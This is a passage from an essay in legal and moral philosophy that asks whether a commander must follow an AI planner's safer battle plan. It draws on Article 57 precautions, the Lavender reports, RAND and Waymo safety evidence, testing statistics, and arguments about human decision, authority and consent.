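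But Gross sees that a variable duty could encourage states to avoid the technology and spend their money on something else. He holds that the duty to use drones includes a duty to develop or acquire them, but leaves open whether states that have drones must share them with states that have none. Generals who disliked being answerable for overrides might likewise decide not to buy planning software, and the people at the river would then have no safer plan to cite. They could still complain about the ministry that never paid for the software if Gross's wider duty applied to it. But if Sassòli and Quintin are right that no state has to buy new technology, Article 57 gives them a complaint only against a commander who has the plan.

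### Checking a target and adopting a campaign plan

Article 57 gives more support to some uses of AI than to others, and checking targets is the easiest to justify. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, breaks this checking into stages. Someone decides what kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method for sorting targets from non-targets, and picks the features to sort by. The sorting follows, and then the search for the person or object. A mistake at any stage can get civilians killed. Wolf argues that armed forces must take precautions at every stage, whereas earlier writers had concentrated on the human operator who reviews the software's suggestions.

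Wolf's example is Lavender, an Israeli system. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that it scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and flagged anyone above a threshold as a suspected militant, and that the operator then checked only that the person was male. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf doesn't claim that Israel used the system in this way. If it did, a higher threshold might have reduced the number of civilians wrongly flagged, even with so little checking by the operator.

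One of Wolf's stages is the choice of sorting method. Soldiers can judge people they meet, analysts can work from data, or software can do part of the job. Wolf doesn't argue that an army must use the software. But if tests showed that using it alongside analysts caught more of their mistakes, an army that owned it would find it hard to say that it had done "everything feasible" without it. The army would then have a duty to use the software as a check, but the analysts could still reject its answer.

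Estimates of harm support a similar duty. In *Deciding under algorithms*, a 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, Geairon, an independent legal researcher, discusses an attack on an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without modelling, a commander knows that the power will fail but has only a vague idea of how long it will be out or what else will stop working. Software could estimate how long the blackout would last, which districts would lose power and how it would affect the water supply and hospitals. Geairon concludes that such tools do not change the rules but raise the level of diligence that commanders must show. A commander who could have obtained the forecast in a few minutes but did not ask for it could hardly claim afterwards that the damage to the hospitals was unforeseeable.

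None of this determines which plan she should choose. The argument supports a duty to comply only if the plan itself counts as a precaution. But a campaign plan covers much more than attacks, and Article 57's detailed duties apply "with respect to attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Decision-support software already extends beyond attacks. A report published by the ICRC, but giving its author's own views, includes "recommendations on military strategy" among the possible uses of these systems.

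At the river, the legal position depends on how the eight additional civilians would die. Suppose shellfire during an attack on the enemy's guns would kill six of them, and the other two would die because the staff's plan closes the only road to the hospital. The duty to choose means and methods with care applies to the shellfire but not to the closed road, which is not an attack. For the road, the commander has only the duty of constant care, which covers all military operations but provides no rule for choosing between two of them.

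The rules can even count against the AI's plan if they are applied to each attack separately. Suppose the plan saves lives overall by beginning with a heavy strike on an ammunition depot, which shortens the fighting. That strike is expected to kill five civilians, while a lighter one would be expected to kill two. If the commander considered only the depot, the lighter strike would seem to be the required precaution. She could answer that the lighter strike would not bring the same military advantage, because the battle would last longer. But then she has to defend the heavy strike by its contribution to the whole operation, and lawyers would ask whether that contribution was definite enough to count.

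The rule about choosing between targets comes closest to governing strategy, since an army that can choose between a bridge and a rail junction is choosing how to fight. But the rule assumes that the army has already decided what military advantage it wants, so it doesn't settle whether a government should fight a short, violent campaign or a long blockade. Defenders of the thesis can argue that the moral reason behind Article 57 applies more broadly than its text, because someone who dies for lack of a hospital has lost as much as someone killed by a shell. This is a reasonable moral argument, but it isn't a rule that states have already accepted.

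### Faster attacks and false precision

The ICRC is wary of the claim that AI will protect civilians. ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, question the supposed effects of decision-support systems on civilian safety and the pace of operations. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* lists military decision-making as one of three uses of AI that pose significant risks. The National (2025) reports that the organisation raised the issue of AI's power to speed up military decisions in its recommendations to the UN Secretary-General. Legal scholars quoted in the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) want urgent international regulation.

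Precautions take time, and software that proposes targets faster than people can check them may leave no time for precautions. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, the limits of human thinking and the opacity of the software can combine to leave people with little part in decisions that are formally theirs. An article in JUSTICE reports the criticism that Israel's rapid production of targets falls short of taking all feasible precautions. It also reports the Israeli military's reply that set procedures require staff to confirm that each target is military and to reduce harm to civilians, though staff need enough time to follow those procedures.

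Speed in planning can also increase the number of attacks. The AI's plan has 40 per cent fewer expected civilian deaths than the staff's, but if faster planning led an army to mount five such crossings instead of three, the expected deaths would still total 60. Gross sees a related danger in precision weapons, which may encourage armed forces to strike in crowded areas they would once have avoided.

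The other worry is that software will turn a judgement about excessive harm into a calculation. Proportionality requires a commander to compare civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. Many lawyers regard the comparison as a judgement she must make in good faith, using everything she knows about the case. A program that reports a strike as "acceptable" must have used some exchange rate between lives and advantage, and she may never learn what it was. Numbers can also shape judgement without replacing it. American forces used to set a number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needed higher approval. The number determined who made the decision, but an officer who works with a limit of 30 every day may begin to think of 29 deaths as acceptable.

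The figures may also leave out a good deal. Geairon warns of an "illusion" of control, because data from war zones are patchy and soon out of date. People repair pipes with whatever they have, and aid travels by informal routes that appear in no database. A school near a target may also be a shelter and a meeting place, and closing it may do lasting harm that no casualty estimate includes. If a model omits these things, its estimate can be precise and still miss the worst of the damage.

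Defenders can accept much of this. They can answer the first worry by arguing that a duty to adopt the safer plan does not require attacking sooner or more often. If the software draws up a plan in ten minutes that would take a staff two days, the commander can spend the time saved checking it. But armies may not use the time this way, because in most wars there is pressure to act before the enemy does, and companies advertise these systems as fast. So the reply works for the commander at the river, who has studied both plans, but it is less reassuring about what will happen once every headquarters has the software.

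Their answer to the second worry is stronger. A commander who compares two plans with the same military result does not have to weigh lives against military advantage. She only has to see that 12 expected deaths are fewer than 20, which is a question of precaution that arises before any question of proportionality. The objection to calculation applies in full when the AI's plan accepts a lower chance of success in return for fewer deaths, or when it saves eight lives but closes the town's schools for a year. She then has to decide which harms matter more, and a duty to comply would give that decision to whoever set the software's objective.

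Defenders can also say that human staffs have blind spots and use rough numbers too. A model that ignores informal aid routes is no worse in that respect than a planner who has never heard of them. But this helps the thesis only if the evidence of the AI's superiority accounts for the slow and indirect harms that Geairon describes. If testers counted only deaths from blasts and bullets, the figure of 12 would not show that civilians were safer under the AI's plan.

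What counts as feasible can change as armies learn from their mistakes. Sassòli and Quintin say that a failed precaution does not make the attack unlawful in retrospect, but it may oblige the attacker to act differently next time. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American aircraft tried to kill Iraqi leaders by bombing positions traced from their satellite phones. Human Rights Watch argued that continuing these strikes after they had missed the leaders and killed civilians could amount to failing to take all feasible precautions. The same might apply to an army that kept a record of its overrides. One override that ended badly would prove little, but if a long series of them in similar operations had led to civilian deaths and gained nothing, a commander would need a specific reason for the next one.

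## The case from the lives lost while a safer system waits

An army that keeps an AI planner in testing until nobody can doubt it will go on fighting with its staff's plans. If the AI's plans really are safer, some of the people who die during the wait would otherwise have lived. This argument from delay applies more to a ministry or regulator that holds a system back than to a commander who rejects one plan. It still matters to the thesis, because many people would agree that commanders should follow a superior AI strategist "once we are sure", and more people may die while we wait to be sure.

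### RAND's forecast for self-driving cars

The argument is best developed for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more people would die if automated cars stayed off the road until they were nearly perfect. They ran 500 scenarios, two of which are described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

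In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. Most buyers are wary, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80 per cent of the miles driven in the United States. But they improve, and by 2035 they are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People adopt them faster, within 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than if they had gone on sale in 2020.

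Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. This is partly because the cars learn from driving, so wider use makes them safer sooner. But the cars in these two scenarios become nearly perfect only about five years apart, so most of the gap seems to come from earlier adoption.

All of this is a forecast. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users supply the assumptions, including how fast the cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model then calculates how many people would die if those assumptions were true. The first scenario is already out of date, since driverless cars did not go on general sale in 2020.

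Kalra did not conclude that the cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought a backlash after a crash might halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else, so the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.)

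### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026. It compares the crashes it has to report to the federal road-safety regulator with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. By its count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, and 95 per cent fewer in which someone was killed or seriously injured (about 3, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers).

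The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo takes their crashes from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

This group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a system could beat it without being as safe as a sober driver in a new car. An insurance study that Swiss Re carried out with Waymo partly addresses this. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models. Other gaps remain, since none of the cities gets much snow and Waymo lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Waymo also says it has not yet driven far enough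 to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

Waymo produces the main figures itself, although it publishes the data and its methods have been peer reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the reviewed studies. One found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the latest figure. The other covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

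Other companies' cars are harder to judge. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the federal crash reports leave out mileage, and that only Waymo has published enough data to make up for this. One operator's record is also weak evidence about another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, the driverless cars of Cruise, a rival company, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Likewise, an army could not rely on another army's success with a different planning system.

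Waymo's results support the argument against delay because they suggest that people were hurt in crashes that a driverless car would have avoided. But they also weaken it, because Waymo achieved them with a fleet of taxis in a few cities, without selling cars to the public. *The Enemy of Good* had treated rapid improvement without widespread use as implausible, and the fewest lives are lost by waiting when such improvement is possible.

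### How much evidence a safety claim needs

Waymo can draw conclusions about injuries but not about deaths because deaths are much rarer, and rarer failures take more trials to rule out. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

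Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even this would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that they were 20 per cent less deadly, testers would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the minimum test distance for injuries is only 3.9 million miles. Any failure during testing raises the minimum.

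In war planning, a catastrophe might mean a campaign in which the plan leads to the loss of an army or to a much wider war. To show that an AI planner causes a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 campaigns, testers would need more campaigns than any army will ever have, about 3,000 if none ended in catastrophe and about 4,700 if one did.

Average losses are easier to measure. Hundreds of comparable operations might show that the AI's plans usually lead to fewer deaths, but a good average over that many operations can hide the risk of a rare disaster. The AI's plan at the river is expected to save 18.5 lives. If its plans saved that many in each operation, but one operation in 1,000 went wrong and killed an extra 18,500 people, the benefit would disappear. Losses that large are possible in a campaign, though not in a single river crossing.

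Defenders of the AI can fairly reply that human staffs have never passed this test either. Kalra and Paddock could compare self-driving cars with a human death rate based on nearly 3 trillion miles of driving a year, but nobody knows how many catastrophes human planners cause per 1,000 campaigns. Anyone who rejects the AI because it lacks a record of 3,000 campaigns would have to reject human staffs for the same reason. But armies have long experience of how human plans go wrong and have built their checks around it. A new kind of planner might fail in ways those checks don't catch.

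Engineers try to make up for the shortage of evidence by choosing their tests well. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* tests a driving system on 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, weighted by importance, instead of over billions of miles. An army could likewise run 3,000 simulated campaigns within days. If none ended in catastrophe, the formula would limit the failure rate only for wars like the simulated ones. The army could not check its choice of campaigns the way engineers can check their choice of traffic cases, because there is no record of ordinary wars comparable to the enormous record of ordinary driving.

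### Where the analogy with cars breaks down

The rarity of wars also limits how quickly an AI planner could improve. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a fault that occurs once in a million miles will appear within days. A planner used in one campaign every few years would learn from its mistakes much more slowly, so an army could not expect early adoption to bring the rapid improvement that RAND assumed for cars. Early adoption would still matter, because people the AI could have saved would die during each year of waiting. The argument can therefore succeed despite the rarity of wars, but it requires more evidence, and for catastrophes it may require more than an army could collect from real wars.

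Enemies also adapt, whereas other drivers don't try to make a taxi crash. An enemy who knew that the convoy software in Iraq relied on recent attacks could have left a road alone for a month and then mined it. The 3/*n* formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one trial to the next, but an intelligent opponent will try to raise it. Testers would need people trying to beat the system, and would have to repeat the tests as opponents learned. Human staffs become predictable too, so enemy adaptation doesn't automatically favor them over the system. Adaptation would defeat the argument only if enemies found the system's weaknesses faster than the army could find and repair them, because the evidence of its superiority would then be out of date.

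Another difference is that one planning system might serve every headquarters. Suppose ten commanders on ten fronts each have a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If ten separate staffs make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten fronts collapse together is negligible. If all ten use one system and the same flaw would ruin every plan, the chance is 1 per cent. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 in both cases, but an army can recover from losing one front and probably not from losing ten. Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from past campaigns, because even a thousand campaigns that never trigger a flaw provide no information about it. This is a reason to keep several systems, or some human staffs, in use, but it does not excuse a single commander who rejects a safer plan, unless her army has asked her to plan independently for this reason.

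#### Whether safer planning would mean more wars

Safer planning could also lead to more wars, as critics fear drones do. If a technology cuts deaths per war by a fraction *r*, the number of wars has to rise by *r*/(1 − *r*) to cancel the benefit. Waymo considers a similar worry, that driverless cars will encourage people to travel more, and says that total mileage would have to rise by over 80 per cent to increase crashes overall. This understates its case, because if cars with 80 per cent fewer crashes replaced all human driving, mileage would have to rise by 400 per cent.

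The margin at the river is much smaller. The AI reduces the expected deaths there from 70 to 51.5, so about 36 per cent more operations of the same kind would cancel the saving, even without counting the enemy's dead. With a smaller increase, the total would still fall, but different people would die. A village that the government would otherwise have left in peace could fairly complain that it had been endangered to make other people safer.

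The objection that making operations less deadly would lead governments to launch more of them could defeat the argument for adopting the system. Further tests of the planner would not help settle this, because they measure deaths per operation and not the number of operations. The evidence would have to come from how governments behave when they expect to lose fewer lives in war, and they might launch many more operations or hardly any more. A legislature could also reduce the danger by making it harder to start a war.

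### Waiting, staged use and running the AI beside the staff

Suppose an army mounts ten operations like the crossing each year. If the AI is as good as it looks, waiting a year to use it would lose an expected 185 lives. But suppose the AI might also have a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000 people during the year, and that another year of testing would be certain to find it. The army should then wait only if it puts the chance of such a flaw above about 1.8 per cent. The figures are invented, and real tests are never certain to find a flaw, but the example shows why counting the lives lost to delay cannot settle whether to wait. Much depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well, and on whether the extra year would reveal anything, because if it didn't, the 185 lives would be lost without any benefit.

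An army can learn more by running the AI beside its human staffs without acting on its advice. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of automated cars did something similar with safety drivers. After a driver took over, engineers worked out whether the car would have crashed without her. Planners could look for obvious errors in the AI's plans, such as a route over a bridge that no longer exists. They could also ask the AI to forecast how many people the staff's plan would kill, and compare that with the number who died.

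If an army tested the AI without following its plans, it could not observe how those plans would have turned out. An engineer can reconstruct a few seconds of traffic with some confidence, but a different military plan would have changed what the enemy did for weeks. Soldiers and civilians would meanwhile face the same danger as if the army had waited. Such a trial is therefore worth running at the start but becomes hard to justify once it stops producing new information.

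Staged use partly avoids both problems. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with regular safety reviews and rules that change as the evidence comes in. An army could follow the AI's plans first for supply convoys, then for small crossings, and so on, moving to the next stage only if losses fell. Small operations are frequent enough to provide evidence, and a bad plan for one of them would not lose the war. But success with convoys may not carry over to a whole campaign, so the army would have the least relevant evidence for the decisions that put the most lives at stake.

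Early users would bear some of the risk while a system's faults were being found. According to figures that Scanlon and colleagues cite, airbags killed 320 people in the United States up to the start of 2009, while frontal airbags saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Engineers made airbags safer as they learned how the bags injured people. Many more people would have died if regulators had waited for a harmless airbag, though this is little comfort to the families of the 320.

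Staged use seems the best of the three policies for a system that has done well in testing. It also limits the complaint of people who die while the army still relies on its human staffs. As long as the army has genuine doubts about the AI and is working to resolve them, it can reply that it did not yet know which plan would protect those people better. That reply becomes less convincing with each successful stage, and a ministry that kept asking for one more trial would eventually have no good reply. It would still be easier to show that the ministry had acted wrongly than to identify its victims, because nobody could say whom the AI would have saved.

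If her army has approved the system for crossings like hers, the commander at the river would need a reason to doubt this particular plan to justify overriding it. A general claim that the AI needs more testing would not be enough. If the army is still running the AI beside its staffs, she has been told not to rely on it, and any complaint about the delay should go to those who set the policy.

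## The case that people at risk are owed a human decision

Soldiers and civilians might accept that the AI's plan is safer and still object to a machine deciding how much danger they face. In civilian life, some of them could raise a similar objection in court. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Huq discusses both rules in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), but doubts that anything justifies a general right of this kind.

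If people at risk in war had such a right, the commander at the river would owe them a human decision. That alone would not excuse her override, since a defendant with a right to a jury can still complain about a bad verdict. Defeating the thesis would require showing either that the right lets her reject a safer plan or that having people make the plan is worth the extra deaths.

### Grasping what a death means

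On one view, anyone who makes a decision that may kill people should be able to understand what a death means. An officer who reads that a plan will kill about 12 civilians can imagine a child waiting for a parent who will never come home, while a planning program treats the 12 as a number to minimise. A plan that only software has weighed would then show the dead no respect, however few they were.

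Part of the case is that people's reasons matter as well as their choices. Suppose two officers each call off an air strike on a school, one because there are children inside and the other because the bomb is expensive. The children survive either way, but their parents could fairly say that the second officer treated them as worthless. Strawser and his colleagues' claim that autonomous weapons lack moral judgement suggests a similar complaint about planning software, which might produce a plan that spares the school, but not for the children's sake. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the common argument that machines will be an improvement because people decide so badly, and hold that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

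The best reply is that people killed by a mistake are no better off because a human made it. The staff's plan is expected to kill eight more civilians, and their families would take little comfort from knowing that whoever chose it understood grief. This doesn't quite refute the dignity argument, because it seems possible to wrong someone without leaving them worse off, as in Smith's case of someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person. But even if a machine's decision insults everyone it endangers, the commander has to weigh that insult, which most people would prefer to being killed, against 18.5 expected deaths.

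Human decisions can be insulting too. Huq points out that the official deciding someone's case may be a hurried stranger who airs her faults and perhaps dislikes her, and that she might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. In war, the stranger might be an exhausted officer who hates the enemy. Some people want a human decision because they hope for mercy, but Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy. A commander might let a beaten enemy column escape when she could lawfully destroy it, and it would be a loss if planning software left no room for that. But she could show the same mercy while carrying out the AI's plan.

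The dignity argument is strongest against an army in which nobody thinks about the deaths. The commander at the river has read both plans, and she can take the 12 deaths expected under the AI's plan as seriously as the 20 expected under the staff's. The staff's figure is also an estimate, and the planners who made it may never have met anyone in the town.

### Having someone to answer for the decision

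A family whose house burned during the crossing might want somebody to explain why and, if the explanation was poor, to apologise. Software can write an apology, but it cannot feel ashamed, lose its command or stand trial. So perhaps the commander owes it to the people she harms to explain her decision, which she can do only if she had reasons of her own.

AI can make such an account hard to give. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, warns that users often can't see how a system reached its output, so they can't question it. The reason may be technical, or it may be secrecy about the data or a lack of time and training. If the family asked why the shells fell on their street, the commander might only be able to say that the system had a good record.

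Asking for reasons can also expose mistakes. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Similarly, someone in the town might know that families are sheltering in a warehouse that the AI's plan treats as empty.

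Huq replies that people are opaque too, and that a defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. He also argues that a person who checks a machine's decisions may add more errors than she removes. After the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that predictions were less accurate when the officers overrode a risk-assessment tool.

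Huq doesn't think letting only the losers appeal would help. Catherine Taylor would appeal, but so would some people with bad cases, and a few of them would win at someone else's expense. An army would face the same problem if any company that disliked its place in the AI's plan could appeal to the commander. The company with the most persuasive captain might get a safer place, and another company would have to take its dangerous one.

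These replies have limits in war. Huq confines his argument to decisions that officials make often and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail. Campaigns are few and unlike one another, so the record of probation officers is weak evidence about commanders. One of his legal points applies better to war. American law gives people a hearing in many decisions about them individually, but a legislature can change everyone's rights without hearing from each person. A war plan is more like a law than a welfare decision in this respect, and no army gives every household a hearing before a battle, whether or not it uses AI.

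People can also be held answerable for an AI's decisions without taking each one themselves. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has "failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". A legislature might set the aims of an army's planning software, a general might answer for approving the software, and an independent inquiry might examine its plans after the war and compensate the victims. The family could then get an explanation and an apology from people who really were responsible.

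If the commander owes people an account of her reasons, she also owes them one when she overrides the AI. If she could say only that humans had drawn up the plan she chose instead, the town would have good reason to feel wronged.

### Whether better advice has authority

Commanders normally take orders from people with authority over them, and it is not obvious that software could ever have such authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account of authority seems to allow it. As Parry and Viehoff explain in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, Raz thinks we normally show that one person has authority over another by showing that the other is likely to do better by following that person's directives than by working things out for herself. Doing better here means acting more closely in line with reasons she already has.

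The commander already has reason to get her force across with as few deaths as possible, and over many crossings she would come closer to that goal by following the AI. Raz does not require an authority to be infallible. The AI may sometimes be wrong when she is right, but if she cannot tell those occasions from the ones when she is mistaken, she may do better by always following it. Raz's account therefore seems to support a duty to comply.

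A defender of the thesis can accept the common objection that knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule. Forecasting recessions better than the finance minister does not give an economist the power to set taxes. The AI only makes recommendations, and the army decides how much weight they carry. But a doctor has no authority over a parent either, and a parent who ignores good medical advice may still wrong her child, because she has a duty to the child. In the same way, the commander could owe it to the people at the river to follow the AI's advice without being the AI's subordinate.

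Parry and Viehoff raise a different difficulty when criticising the view that the laws of war have authority over soldiers because soldiers behave better by following them than by trusting their own judgement. They think this comparison leaves out other things the soldiers could do. In one of their examples, Dean, an ambulance driver, gets overexcited at speed. He endangers fewer pedestrians if he follows a radio controller's directions along quieter streets, but he would endanger fewer still if he listened to soothing music, which would drown out the controller. Dean should put on the music, so he has no duty to obey the controller, even if he can't be bothered to find his headphones.

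The commander has a third option, which is to adopt the AI's plan unless she finds a clear mistake in it. Suppose an average of 70 people die in crossings like this one when she follows her staff, and 51.5 when she always follows the AI. If checking for clear mistakes brought the average down to 50, she would have no duty to follow the AI without checking. But Parry and Viehoff insist that an alternative has to work for people with their actual failings. If she tended to see mistakes that weren't there, and the average with checking rose to 54, she ought to follow the AI every time. The case for an unconditional duty to comply therefore depends on showing that commanders cannot be trusted to identify even obvious errors.

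They also argue that someone can be right to follow an authority and still wrong the people who suffer as a result. Bella, a lifeguard, skipped the training session that covered the location of a hidden sandbank. An expert on the beach can direct her along it to two drowning swimmers, but a third will drown while she saves them. With the training, she could have saved all three. Bella ought to follow the expert's directions, because that is the best she can do now, but she still wrongs the third swimmer and owes compensation for his death. If an army neglected its staff's training and relied on an AI to make up for it, its commanders might be right to follow the AI, but anyone whom better-trained officers would have saved would still have a complaint against the army.

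#### People outside the army's authority

In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) considers who has to accept an authority's mistakes. When a legitimate court convicts an innocent man in good faith, one might argue that he has a duty to accept the verdict, because he lives under the court's authority just as his jailer does. David Estlund has defended a prominent version of this argument. But if a state mistakenly orders its citizens to attack another country, that country's people have no such duty, because they never lived under the authority that made the mistake.

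The soldiers at the river are in the same position as the convicted man. Their army has authority over them, and if it orders its commanders to follow a well-tested AI, the soldiers may have to accept the occasional bad plan. Civilians on the far bank may be citizens of another country and have no duty to accept the army's mistakes, even if the system was properly approved.

This is the best reason to doubt that the AI's authority could settle what the commander owes foreign civilians. But the staff has no authority over them either, so this doesn't favour the staff's plan. If authority can't justify either plan, what matters to these civilians is how much danger each plan puts them in and whether the army has a good enough reason for it. On that basis they would prefer the AI's plan, with 12 expected deaths, to the staff's, with 20, at least if the AI's plan did not simply move the danger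 onto some of them.

Renzo thinks an order from a legitimate state creates a presumption in favour of obeying it. A soldier may weigh the order's merits for himself only if he has good grounds for thinking it is a mistake and is confident enough that it is. He doesn't have to investigate every order, but he has to look harder when a mistake is likely or would do serious harm. An order to follow the AI could work the same way. The commander would normally adopt the AI's plan, but she would have to examine it closely if it endangered a whole town, and could reject it if she found good evidence of a mistake.

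### What soldiers agreed to when they enlisted

When soldiers enlist, they give other people the power to send them into danger. Those who joined before planning software existed might say that they gave this power only to human officers. They might have a point. If a patient agrees to an operation by one surgeon and the hospital substitutes another without telling her, she can complain that she never agreed to the change, even if the second surgeon is more skilled and improves her odds.

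However, recruits don't choose their commander or her staff's methods. Armies replace officers, maps and computers without asking the soldiers, and few soldiers would say that a new weather model had broken the terms of their enlistment. They have accepted a chain of command, and they are getting what they signed up for as long as a human officer decides to adopt the AI's plan and gives the orders. They would have a stronger complaint if the army let software issue orders directly. Telling recruits in advance would remove that complaint for volunteers, but not for conscripts.

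It is harder to know what people at risk would choose if they knew the odds. Some people do turn down better odds. Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from the community. People then chose where to look, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq also cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. That is weaker evidence, because the patients may have had no reason to think virtual care was safer.

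Such preferences may not last. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising now may seem sensible and ordinary to our children. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review essay about his article, suggests that people may one day call for governments to let AI decide. If so, a commander who overrode the AI because her soldiers preferred human plans would have to check that they still did.

Even a sincere preference can justify an override only to the people who share it. The households in Flint whose bad pipes stayed in the ground may not have joined the pressure to drop the tool. Likewise, soldiers who prefer the AI's plan have not accepted the extra danger. Their legislature might be able to accept it for them by passing a law that only human staffs may plan operations. But it has no power to accept eight more expected deaths on behalf of foreigners, so Renzo's distinction matters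 here too.

### What campaigners want and what the law requires

Campaigners have asked governments to leave the decision to humans. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have taken a series of steps. These include ensuring meaningful human control of military systems and guaranteeing that nobody will automate life-and-death decisions in practice while leaving a person nominally in charge. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the British group Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules prevent it from being the "primary basis for life and death decisions". The group says that both AI systems that recommend targets and autonomous weapons threaten a body of law built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making".

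Both proposals deal more with targets than with whole plans, though Human Rights Watch also says that using AI to recommend courses of action can undermine human judgement. At the river, a moratorium would cover the parts of the AI's plan that chose targets, such as the guns on the far bank.

Article 36 also says that "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" should not outweigh the harm people have suffered in real wars. The river case is such a scenario, and citing its figures to defend today's targeting systems would be dishonest. But the thesis is about a system that has already been shown to save lives. The benefits of such a system would not be imaginary, and a campaigner who still opposed it would have to rely on one of the arguments about dignity, answerability, authority or consent.

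Some lawyers think that the law of war requires human judgement for each attack. The ICRC has argued that the law requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements, and that decision-support systems must leave them able to do so. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disagrees. On his reading, Article 57 requires somebody or something to carry out an analysis before an attack, and a machine may one day do this at least as well as a person. He wants the legal standard to be the best possible application of the rules, rather than the best that humans can manage.

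Jensen shows that governments were divided over human control when he wrote. Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control over selecting targets. Britain thought direct human involvement in every detail might not be practical or desirable. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself", because treaties aim to protect civilians and human control is only one way to do that.

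States are so divided that it is hard to find a settled rule requiring human judgement for every attack. Campaigners can reply that this is why they want new rules. If Jensen is right, the law permits a commander to follow the AI, but that does not mean she must. His argument also leaves her responsible for the attacks. He reads the treaty's reference to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack as covering every level of command, including officers who send autonomous weapons into battle. An officer who adopted the AI's plan would be deciding upon the attacks in that plan in this sense.

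### When following the AI counts as a human decision

If the commander reads the AI's plan and orders her force to carry it out, a human has decided. Whether this satisfies the people at risk depends on how much of a decision they are owed. A signature alone is clearly not enough. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, argue that people do not exercise human control in any substantive sense if they press a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt without understanding what they are doing. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person named by the Lavender system, and that one officer described being no more than a rubber stamp.

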